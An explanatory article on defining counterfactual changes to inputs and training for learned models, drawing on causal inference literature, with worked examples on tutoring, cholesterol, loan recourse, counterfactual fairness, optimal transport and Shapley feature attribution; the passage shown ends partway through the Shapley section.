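# Specifying counterfactual training and test conditions for learned AI models

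## What it means to change one condition for a learned model

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. The formula may be a sum of two terms or the neural network behind a chatbot, with many billions of parameters. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, and people run the model on their own inputs.

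Training conditions are whatever shaped the model's parameters: the examples, their order, the target the training procedure pushed the outputs towards, and the random numbers it drew. Test conditions are whatever the model receives when someone runs it, such as a question and its exact wording, earlier instructions, attached documents, or hints about who is asking.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some condition had been different. Evaluators need counterfactuals about both training and testing. A hospital may want to know whether a model's advice would have changed if the patient had been a woman. A company that saw a model behave well in a test wants to know whether it would have behaved as well in ordinary use. A researcher who finds an unwanted behavior in a model wants to know whether it would have appeared without certain training documents. Each of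 these questions has a single answer only after someone specifies how the change is made and what stays the same.

### Three readings of "had X been different"

Suppose a school has a model that predicts exam scores from two features: T, a pupil's weekly hours of tutoring, and H, the number of homework assignments the pupil hands in each week. Training produced this formula:

predicted score = 40 + 2T + 3H

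A pupil gets one hour of tutoring and hands in six assignments, so the model predicts 60. What would it have predicted if the pupil had gotten two hours?

At the school, an extra hour of tutoring causes a pupil to hand in one more assignment. But pupils with two hours of tutoring typically hand in four assignments, while those with one hour hand in six, because teachers send tutors to pupils who have fallen behind. Tutoring and homework are correlated features, meaning they vary together in the data, whether or not either causes the other.

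| Reading of "had T been 2" | T | H | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change T and nothing else | 2 | 6 | 62 | +2 |
| Change T and let its effects follow | 2 | 7 | 65 | +5 |
| Look at typical cases in which T is 2 | 2 | 4 | 56 | −4 |

The formula is the same in every row. Even the sign of the answer depends on the reading.

Someone checking how the formula uses tutoring should change T and nothing else. This requires only the model, though it can produce an input unlike any real pupil. Someone forecasting next term's predictions, after the school pays for an extra hour for everyone, should also let homework change in response. The formula doesn't describe how tutoring affects homework, so the forecaster needs a causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes. Someone who knows only that a pupil has two hours of tutoring, and has to guess the model's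 output, should look at typical pupils with that much tutoring.

The philosopher Zili Dong distinguishes the top two rows using standard terms from causal inference. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong explains that the total effect of X is the difference that setting X makes through all causal paths, while the direct effect is the difference it makes when an investigator also holds all the other variables fixed.

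An intervention is a change that someone makes to a variable from outside, and looking at typical cases involves none. Teachers' reasons for assigning tutors act as a confounder, something that varies with the factor under study and also affects the outcome. Even if the formula gave tutoring no weight, pupils with two hours would still have predictions six points lower than pupils with one. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) warn against treating such a comparison as an experiment, because waiting until the right value turns up is a way of sampling. They add that the value may never turn up, and people often want to ask about values outside past experience.

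### Versions of a change

Choosing a reading does not determine how the change happens. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have the most developed theory of this because they often have to compare treatments that nobody assigned.

Y(x) denotes the outcome a person would have if X took the value x. The consistency condition links this hypothetical outcome to data: if X equals x, the observed outcome Y equals Y(x). The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, divides this condition into two requirements. Investigators must describe x precisely enough for Y(x) to have a definite value, and some people in the data must have received the treatment described. Suppose a study defines "heart transplant" as an operation by a surgeon with at least ten recent transplants, but every surgeon in the records has done between five and nine. The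 definition meets the first requirement but not the second, because no patient in the data received that treatment.

The trouble with description is that one label can cover several versions, that is, several concrete ways of carrying out the same nominal change. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, therefore give the outcome a further index. Y(x,k) is a person's outcome when X takes the value x by means k, where k might stand for the surgeon. The versions make no difference to the outcome if

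Y(x,k) = Y(x,k′) for all versions k and k′.

This is called treatment variation irrelevance. An intervention is well-defined when its description is detailed enough that the equation holds however the unspecified details are filled in. Hernán and Robins give the example of running round a park. A study of exercise should state how long, how often and how hard people run, but it need not state whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise, since experts agree that direction doesn't affect health. The experts could be wrong, and a later discovery might show that a question that now looks precise is vague.

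The equation can hold for one outcome and fail for another. In Hernán and Robins's example, how a person became obese may matter a great deal for their heart health, but not at all for whether they get an interview from an employer who decides after looking at a photograph.

If the equation fails, an experiment still yields a number. When chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets which version, the average outcome among the treated is

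E[Y | X = x] = Σₖ P(k | x) · E[Y(x,k)],

where E stands for an average and P(k | x) is the share of treated people who received version k. Say that 5% of one surgeon's patients die and 25% of another's. A trial in which the safer surgeon does four-fifths of the operations finds a death rate of 9%; reverse the shares and it finds 21%. Both trials would report "the effect of surgery".

Equal shares would not guarantee equal results either, because results can also depend on who gets which version. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomized trials with identical populations and protocols, where the protocol doesn't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, hospitals assign surgeons without considering risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die when inexperienced surgeons operate on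 them. Randomization was sound in both trials, so confounding cannot explain the difference in deaths.

Such numbers can still be useful. A patient who cannot choose a surgeon, for example, may want the average over surgeons. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that an ordinary estimate measures the outcome if everyone received the treatment in the version they would have got under present arrangements. In observational data, this holds only after adjusting for anything that influences both treatment and version, such as a health plan that affects both whether a patient has surgery and who operates. A statement like "surgery beats radiation" then applies to the current way of assigning surgeons. Some version of radiation, given to everyone, could still do better than every version of surgery.

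Sometimes researchers define categories after taking measurements, such as by recording minutes of exercise and then sorting people into those above and below 30 minutes a day. VanderWeele and Hernan describe two ways, from earlier work on heart disease, to interpret a policy that everyone exercise at least 30 minutes. People below 30 minutes could move up to exactly 30, or each could receive a duration drawn at random from similar people already above it. Both policies meet the requirement, but they could prevent different numbers of heart attacks.

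Another difficulty is that some changes cannot happen alone. Hernán and Robins describe a man, Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another universe, identical until his 35th birthday, he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. In both universes Zeus received a compound treatment, which is a change that combines the factor of interest (weight) with other factors that change along with it (less exercise or more food).

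### The cholesterol example

Total cholesterol is an example of a condition that has different versions without any such side effects. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines describe a hypothetical population in which total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Each is either low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if only one is high.

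| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose people with high total cholesterol have a risk of 0.3, and we lower their total to medium. Their risk drops to 0.1 if LDL falls but rises to 0.8 if HDL falls. The instruction "lower total cholesterol from high to medium" fits both changes, so it doesn't determine the resulting risk.

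The average risk is different again among people who already have a medium total. In this population, 20% have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. So 12% of people have high HDL with low LDL, which carries a risk of 0.1, and 32% have the reverse, which carries a risk of 0.8. Their average risk is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61. This is the correct average for people with medium cholesterol, but no individual patient will have that risk after their cholesterol is lowered.

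As Spirtes and Scheines point out, a randomized trial of a cholesterol drug would not reveal that its result depends on how the drug works. If the drug lowers LDL in a share w of patients and HDL in the rest, the treated group's risk is 0.8 − 0.7w. The drug therefore looks beneficial if it lowers LDL in more than about 71% of patients, and harmful if it does so in fewer. They would rather an investigator report the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, assign probabilities to the possible mechanisms, or say "can't tell" than give one number as if it were the only one.

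They also describe a population in which the ambiguity is harmless. The risk of heart disease there is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, regardless of which kinds of cholesterol make it up. Lowering the total therefore has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on a second illness in their example, which depends only on HDL.

Tsao and colleagues give the general formula for the linear case. Let an aggregate A be the weighted sum α₁A₁ + … + αₙAₙ, and let a one-unit increase in component Aⱼ change the outcome by βⱼ. If someone raises A by one unit by changing each component by dⱼ, so that Σ αⱼdⱼ = 1, the outcome changes by Σ βⱼdⱼ. Suppose there are two components, each with weight 1, and their effects are +3 and −2. Raising A by one unit then changes the outcome by +3 if only the first component changes, −2 if only the second does, and +0.5 if they share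 the increase equally. The split makes no difference only if every βⱼ is the same multiple of its αⱼ. Tsao and colleagues hold that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some rule for the split, even when nobody states it.

When variables are summed or averaged, it can even be unclear which one is the cause. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) contains a small model in which X₁ influences Y₁ while Y₂ influences X₂. Raising the average of the Xs by changing X₁ changes the average of the Ys, but raising it by changing X₂ leaves the Ys unchanged.

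### The dispute over vague interventions

Hernán and Robins think much of this is a defect in the question. They regard "weight gain of 20 kg" as too vague to define a counterfactual outcome because it leaves open whether Zeus lives or dies, and they want investigators to refine the treatment until "no meaningful vagueness remains". They accept that experts decide by agreement when the treatment is specific enough, and that some vagueness always remains. In *Does water kill?*, Hernán (2016) treats consistency as one of the conditions a number must meet to be interpreted as a causal effect.

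Under this view, something can count as a cause even if people cannot actually manipulate it, though critics have read the view otherwise. Hernán and Robins note that scientists considered the effects of gene variants sufficiently well defined before anyone could edit a gene. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, likewise argue that the ideal is to be specific about the change, and that feasibility matters only when a practical decision is near. Their example is the claim that a group of Caucasians would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean". The claim leaves unclear whether the change would date from conception and whose genes the group would have had. They do not object to calling race a cause, only to attaching "20%" to it before readers share an understanding of the change.

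Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that obesity has a well-defined effect however a person came to be obese. In a causal model, do(X = x) means replacing the equation that normally produces X with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. Pearl defines the effect of obesity as whatever follows from this minimal change. Diet and exercise are ways to change weight, and he counts their side effects as effects of diet and exercise, not of weight. Consistency is then a theorem, not an assumption. He notes that nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air inside, yet people talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the ride. If an effect were defined only for a particular way of changing its cause, doctors would also have to stop speaking of the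 effects of blood pressure, since drugs and exercise lower it in different ways.

Pearl (2019) explains in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* how knowing a variable's effect can be useful even when nobody can change that variable directly. Suppose a diet changes cholesterol by a units, each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by b, and the diet affects life expectancy only through cholesterol. The diet's effect on life expectancy is then ab. If b is zero, a researcher knows without trying any diet that none can prolong life by changing cholesterol. The claim about b can also be tested indirectly, because in some models an experiment on the diet can contradict what the assumed equations predict.

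Pearl extends the argument to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The system learns the consequences of the actions it tries, but predicting the effect of an untried action requires a causal model. Under some causal structures, no algorithm can infer that effect from the results of the actions already tried.

In his eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, Tyler VanderWeele calls an intervention well-defined if the event X = x, together with the state of the universe and the laws of nature, entails a single outcome for each person, or a single distribution of outcomes. The intervention is ambiguous when X = x is compatible with several states of the universe that lead to different outcomes. It is easy to imagine one gene variant being different and all else the same. But for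 a town to be at 30 degrees instead of 40, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns might also have to differ, and there might be more than one way for them to do so. Actions that people can take may be ambiguous too. For example, "take the pill" is ambiguous if it matters whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening. Pearl's answer to the temperature case is to hold wind and pressure fixed and change only the temperature.

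Pearl has the stronger argument about side effects. The harm done by giving up exercise is not part of the effect of weight, and we can recognize this without knowing how to add weight alone. His argument is much weaker for total cholesterol, which is by definition the sum of its parts. No surgery on the equations can change the total while leaving every part the same, so someone has to specify which part changes. Dong therefore treats the two problems separately. An investigator may be able to recover the effect of interest despite an instrument's side effects, but a variable that combines unlike components usually needs to be replaced by those components. Pearl partly accepts this, granting that obesity ought to be a list of several factors instead of a single index, and that a partly specified action such as "paint the wall red or blue" yields a range of values.

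### Changing the input and changing the training

Comparing outcomes under two conditions is far easier with a learned model than in medicine, where a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. An evaluator can run the same model twice with identical parameters and see both outcomes. A fixed-model counterfactual compares f(x; θ) with f(x′; θ), where θ denotes the parameters, f(x; θ) is the output on input x, and x′ is the altered input. Every comparison in the tutoring table was of this kind, because the formula never changed.

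If the inputs are numbers in separate cells, an evaluator can make Pearl's minimal change by overwriting one cell and leaving its neighbours alone. Text isn't divided into such cells, so changing a patient's gender in a written question could mean swapping a pronoun or rewriting the medical history to match, and a model may respond differently to each version. Seeing both outcomes does not show which x′ the evaluator meant.

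Other questions concern the model's parameters. Training turns data D and a random seed s, a number that sets the order of examples and other chance choices, into parameters θ = Train(D, s). A retrained-model counterfactual changes the data to D′, runs training again to get θ′ = Train(D′, s′), and compares f(x; θ) with f(x; θ′) for the same input x.

Suppose the school had assigned tutoring by lottery. For a pupil with one hour of tutoring and six assignments, the existing formula would still predict 60, because the inputs are the same. A model trained on data from the lottery years might predict a different number, because tutoring would no longer be a sign that a pupil had fallen behind, and its weight might be 4 instead of 2. The answer to "What would the model have predicted under a lottery?" therefore depends on whether "the model" means the existing one or the one the school would have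 trained on lottery data.

There is also more than one way to retrain a model on altered data. If developers remove all discussion of AI from a language model's training text, they must either replace it with other text or train on less, and they must decide whether to rerun the later stages of training unchanged. Two runs on identical data with different random seeds generally end in different parameters, so the altered data would produce a distribution over models, which VanderWeele's definition allows for. A single retrained model is one draw from that distribution. Before attributing a difference to the data, a researcher has to know how much two models trained on the same data would differ.

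## A loan applicant with a higher salary or a different sex

When a model refuses a loan application, the applicant may ask what would have changed the decision. She may want advice about what to do before applying again, or she may be making a complaint and asking whether the model would have approved her if she had been a man. Researchers have used counterfactuals to answer both questions, and both answers depend on what else changes when the applicant's salary or sex changes.

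### The nearest input and the smallest action

A nearest counterfactual explanation is the input most like the applicant's own that the model would accept. If x₀ is the applicant's features and h is the model, the explanation is the x that minimizes dist(x, x₀) among those with h(x) ≠ h(x₀), where dist is a distance measure that someone has to choose. Recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavorable decision.

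Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show why the nearest accepted input can be poor advice. In their example, a loan applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model adds the salary to five times the balance and approves the loan if the total is above $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000. A search that treats the two features as independent finds that raising either the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000 would bring the total to $225,000.

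In this example, however, people save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U is everything else that affects the balance. A raise of $10,000 therefore adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, and the total goes up by 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = $25,000.

| Change | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Raise the salary, hold the balance | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
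| Raise the balance, hold the salary | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise the salary, let savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

Some of the printed figures need small corrections. The raise to $85,000 is 13.3%, not 14%. All three changes land exactly on the threshold, where the formula gives neither approval nor refusal, so each needs a dollar more. Karimi and colleagues also count the $5,000 deposit as about twice as large a change as the $10,000 raise, because they divide each change by the feature's range in their simulated data. Salaries there have about 3.2 times the standard deviation of balances, which would make the deposit about 1.6 times as large as the raise. In dollars it is half as large, so which action is "smallest" depends on the units.

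The $100,000 answer also ignores the effect of salary on the applicant's balance. At that salary the balance would rise to $32,500, so the input the search found would occur only if the applicant spent the extra savings. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual produces exactly that input only if the changed features affect no others. Ignoring such effects makes the advice too demanding here, but in their second example the advice may fail. A farming team learns that its rice would yield more at a higher altitude, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 meters of height, so the predicted yield may not improve.

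They also tried their method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The action requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they count as 42% less effort. Across 50 people who were refused, actions from the older method took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on equations that they fitted to the records by linear regression, and on the assumption that the fitted relations are causal.

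### Computing the counterfactual

Karimi and colleagues use a three-step procedure from Judea Pearl. For the $10,000 raise it goes as follows.

1. Infer the person's unobserved factors (abduction). Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, and the applicant has $25,000, so U = $2,500.
2. Make the change (action). Replace whatever normally determines the salary with the constant $85,000, and leave the savings equation alone.
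3. Recompute what depends on the change (prediction). The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Without the first step, the answer would be about an average person. People who earn $85,000 in this example have $25,500 in the bank on average, so the total would be $212,500 and the loan would be refused. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that recourse needs some form of reasoning about the individual, because the average effects of an intervention can give a very different result.

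The second step can be done in two ways when the applicant changes a feature that has causes of its own. Suppose the applicant gets a $5,000 raise and also borrows $2,500 from family. If the borrowed money is added to what the applicant usually saves from salary, the balance is 25,000 + 1,500 + 2,500 = $29,000 and the total reaches $225,000. If the intervention instead fixes the balance at $27,500, cutting its link to salary, the total is $217,500. Karimi and colleagues point out that sometimes only one of these interventions is possible. An insulin injection, for example, adds to the body's own regulation of insulin and cannot switch it off.

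Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, also search for a nearby input that the model accepts, but they account for how features depend on their causes. For a feature with known causes, they measure distance from the value predicted by those causes in the new input, not from the person's original value. At a salary of $75,000, the savings equation predicts a balance of $22,500, so a balance of $30,000 is $7,500 away, instead of $5,000 from the applicant's original $25,000. At $85,000, the method prefers a balance of $25,500, which leaves out the $2,500 the applicant originally had above the equation's prediction.

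This measure is meant to exclude changes that nobody could make. But advice to get a master's degree without getting older can still pass as realistic, because the data contain people of the applicant's age who have one. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that statistical likelihood cannot show whether a change is feasible. Their method needs at least partial causal knowledge, such as the fact that age only goes up, or people to label proposed changes as possible or impossible.

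Advice can also affect more than the model's output. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how recommended actions change applicants' features and the underlying outcome, which for a lender is repayment, but it still assumes that the causal model is known. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) compares nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse with a third method, which aims to improve the outcome itself. The difference matters for the loan from family, which raises the applicant's score without improving their ability to repay.

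### Counterfactual fairness

No applicant can act on "had you been a man", but the same three steps can be used to judge whether a decision was fair. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a protected attribute A, such as sex or race, and other features X. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

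for every prediction y and every other possible value a′. Both sides start from the same facts about the person. On the right-hand side, A takes a different value and everything it causes changes accordingly, while the person's inferred background factors stay as they are.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. As an example with invented numbers, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, and let X = A + U be the driver's preference for red cars. A group member with U = 2 then has X = 3.

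| Pricing rule | Actual price | Change A, hold X fixed | Change A, let X follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × X | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| 100 × (X − A) | 200 | 300 | 200 |

The first rule never uses race, so changing the race entry alone has no effect on the price. Yet it charges this driver 100 more than they would have paid outside the group. The second rule uses race to cancel its influence on the choice of car, so the price depends only on aggressiveness. This rule is counterfactually fair, though the price would jump if an auditor changed only the race entry. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear model, fitting accident rates to car color and race together gives a rule of the second kind.

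Some effects of a protected attribute may not be unfair. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and the gap vanished within departments. Whether a rejected woman would have had better chances as a man therefore depends on whether her choice of department changes too. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of their definition that permit effects along chosen causal paths.

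The verdict also depends on whose causal model the auditor uses. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two observers who disagree about whether gender acts directly on the outcome. At a cutoff of 0.70, the counterfactual comparison finds women 15 points less likely than men to pass under the first observer's model, but 3.7 points more likely under the second's, which omits the direct effect.

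Another choice is which background factors to keep in the counterfactual. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) draws fresh random noise instead of keeping the person's own, because noise can stand for outside disturbances, such as a neighbor who distracts a pupil from homework. Counterfactual fairness then reduces to requiring that, among people who share the same inferred characteristic, predictions have the same distribution in each group. Whether a fresh draw makes sense depends on what the noise represents. If the loan applicant's extra $2,500 comes from thrift, it should stay in the counterfactual, but if it was a lucky win, there is a case for drawing again. With a fresh draw, the applicant would reach the threshold at a salary of $85,000 only about 16% of the time.

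### Pairing people across groups

All of these calculations need a causal model, and lenders rarely have one. Changing only the entry for sex doesn't need one, but it can describe an unlikely person. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give the example of a man who concludes that as a woman he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg.

Their alternative is to pair members of one group with members of the other. The pairing must use up both groups exactly, so that the men's counterfactual counterparts together have the same distribution of features as actual women. Many pairings, including a random one, meet this condition. De Lara and colleagues favor optimal transport, which chooses the pairing that minimizes some measure of the total difference between partners, often the sum of squared distances.

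Suppose three men are 170, 180 and 190 cm tall, and three women are 160, 165 and 175 cm tall. If we pair them in order of height, the squared height differences add up to 10² + 15² + 15² = 550, and every other pairing gives a larger sum. The tallest man's counterpart is therefore the 175 cm woman. When there is only one feature, optimal transport with squared distances always matches people of equal rank.

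De Lara and colleagues prove that this method gives the same counterfactuals as certain causal models, including linear ones with additive noise. In those linear models, changing sex shifts everyone's features by the same amounts, and a uniform shift is also the way to move one group onto the other with the least total change. The result also requires that the men's features, had they been women, would have the same distribution as those of actual women. This holds if nothing influences both sex and the other features.

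The two methods can disagree completely under other causal models. Suppose a feature equals U in men and −U in women, where U is distributed symmetrically around zero. The feature then has the same distribution in both groups, so optimal transport leaves each man's value unchanged, while the causal model reverses its sign. We cannot tell from data on the two groups which answer is right.

De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, question whether optimal transport should be the default. When features vary continuously, infinitely many pairings fit the same two groups. With more than one feature, there are several ways to match people by rank, including optimal transport and matching features one at a time in a chosen order. De Lara and Ganassali work out which causal assumptions would justify each version and stress that such assumptions are untestable.

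*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) describes a method that matches variables in the order given by a causal graph. For loan applicants, it would match salaries first, then balances given those salaries. Someone still has to supply the graph, but not the equations.

### Whether sex can change on its own

Both approaches assume that sex is distinct from the features it affects. Courts have sometimes made a similar assumption. In a ruling that Pearl cites and Phenomenal World (2019) discusses, the question is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

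Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, thinks this is the wrong test. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning one that both describes and evaluates an action. On this view, measuring the effect of race on otherwise identical people is not enough to detect discrimination. Detecting it also requires an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

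Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply a related argument to causal diagrams. An arrow from sex to choice of department presupposes modularity, which means that someone could alter this one link without changing sex or any of its other effects. They compare sex with being Catholic. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of it. They grant that individual Catholics may skip Mass, but a religion without the Mass, the Pope or the resurrection would not be Catholicism, so its effects would not be those of Catholicism. They argue that sex as a social status is similar, since part of its meaning is that people regard mathematics as a male field. On this view, holding such features fixed while changing sex changes what "sex" refers to.

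This objection is stronger than the complaint that nobody can change an applicant's sex, which Pearl's account of causation already answers. It resembles the problem with total cholesterol, except that the parts of cholesterol are known, while people disagree about what makes up sex or race.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise another problem, which is how to judge similarity. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to Nora, a Latina applicant with an income of $40,000. Supposing that Nora had earned $60,000 changes one number, but supposing that she had not been Latina requires ranking possible Noras by how similar they are to the real one, and different rankings can give contradictory answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart want anyone who uses such counterfactuals to state which ranking they chose and the value judgments behind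 it.

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) objects that causal fairness methods start from the protected feature alone and so miss the influence of people's surroundings, which no individual's features can capture.

### Changing a perception or a signal

One reply is to intervene on what the decision-maker perceives, a proposal that Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, attributes to Greiner and Rubin. An employer's belief about an applicant's race can change while the applicant stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this approach predominant in causal inference and say it could decide discrimination claims in court. Weinberger notes, however, that the present employer's perception cannot explain how earlier discrimination affected the applicant's qualifications.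 Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, add that if race is partly made up of names and schooling, the perception of race is closely connected to the perception of those too.

Weinberger proposes changing a signal of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, some stereotypically Black and some stereotypically white. Mossé and colleagues report that the résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. Because the name stands in for race, the experimenters had to change it to one the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of the other group. For example, they dropped Maurice and Jerome because survey respondents did not perceive these as Black names.

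Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the sidewalk for them. Capes don't explain why Royals have their status. Weinberger accepts this but replies that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to find out whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently.

The reply works for the narrow question of whether a lender's model responds to the sex entry or first name on an application, since the lender can change either one and see whether the output changes. This test doesn't show whether the applicant's salary would have been higher had she been a man. Weinberger thinks the usual trouble with "changing race" is that there are too many distinct interventions, each with its own effects. An experimenter could change a person's appearance, how others view the person, or whether the person's society has racial disparities. A person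 who had lived a whole life as a member of another race might never have applied for the same job.

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may be made up of other features but deny that this rules out causal claims. They put race in one causal model and its constituents in a more detailed one, with a mapping between the two. A change of race is then any change in the constituents that maps to a change of race. Modularity has to hold only within each model, so race and names no longer have to appear as separate variables in the same diagram.

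Race then has a single effect only if different ways of changing its constituents have about the same effect. The same condition lets researchers ignore differences between versions of a medical treatment, but it may not hold for race. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, both change the race a reader would probably infer, but they may change the number of callbacks by different amounts. Mossé and colleagues regard it as largely an empirical question whether race groups such changes well enough to be useful as a cause.

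They also argue that facts alone cannot settle which features should change along with a protected attribute. In a case before the US Supreme Court, an employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed his sex, but the majority kept his attraction to men fixed, while the dissenters kept his attraction to his own sex fixed.

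The résumé experiment involves a similar decision. With only the name changed, the same résumé may describe a typical white applicant but a very unusual Black one. An auditor who believes that Black and white graduates of the same school deserve the same chances can still accept the comparison. But to conclude that there is no discrimination, the auditor would also have to assume that no other comparison matters, such as one that changes both the school and the name.

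## A classifier with one input feature taken away

An auditor who has changed the first name on a loan application might also ask what the model would have predicted without a name. People ask the same about any input whose importance they want to measure. But most models cannot run with an input missing. The school's formula for exam scores, 40 + 2T + 3H, needs a number for tutoring. Deleting 2T gives the same answer as setting T to zero, so the result is a prediction for a pupil who gets no tutoring rather than for one whose tutoring hours are unknown.

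### Four ways to remove a feature

Let S be the features that stay, xₛ their values in the input under study, and v(S) the prediction with only those features. Researchers commonly define v(S) in one of four ways:

- Fill in a fixed value r for whatever is missing: v(S) = f(xₛ, r). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give zero, the average and a blurred image as typical choices of r.
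- Draw the missing features from their overall distribution, ignoring the features that stay, and average the predictions: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, X′)], where X′ is the random draw.
- Draw the missing features from their distribution given the features that stay: v(S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ].
- Retrain without the missing features: v(S) = fₛ(xₛ), where fₛ is a new model that has only ever had the features in S.

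Drawing the removed feature's value from its overall distribution is called "marginal" or "interventional", and drawing it from its distribution given the other features is called "conditional" or "observational". *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that fixed values and marginal draws have been the easiest to use because they need only the existing model. Conditional draws also require an estimate of how the features depend on each other.

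Suppose a model takes two features and ignores the second, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The true outcome equals x₁, so the model is always right. For the input (1, 1), it predicts 1.

| Features that stay | Fixed value of 0 | Marginal draw | Conditional draw | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
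| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The methods disagree only in the row where x₁ is missing. A marginal draw of x₁ averages 0, while a draw conditional on x₂ = 1 averages 0.8. A model retrained on x₂ alone would learn 0.8 × x₂, the best available guess at the outcome, so it would also predict 0.8.

The last two columns match because the original model makes the best possible predictions. If the outcome were x₂ but faulty training had still produced f = x₁, a model retrained on x₂ alone would predict 1. The conditional draw would still give 0.8, because it averages the old model's outputs without using the outcome.

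### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players earns together. Features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the prediction when it joins. Since the change can depend on who has already joined, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

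φⱼ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, and S contains the features that come before j. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction with all features and the prediction with none, which is 1 in the example.

With marginal draws, adding x₁ always raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and adding x₂ never changes it. x₁ therefore gets a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0.

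Conditional draws give a different result. If x₁ joins before x₂, it again gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. If x₂ joins before x₁, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.8, and x₁ adds only the remaining 0.2. The averages are:

- x₁: (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6
- x₂: (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4

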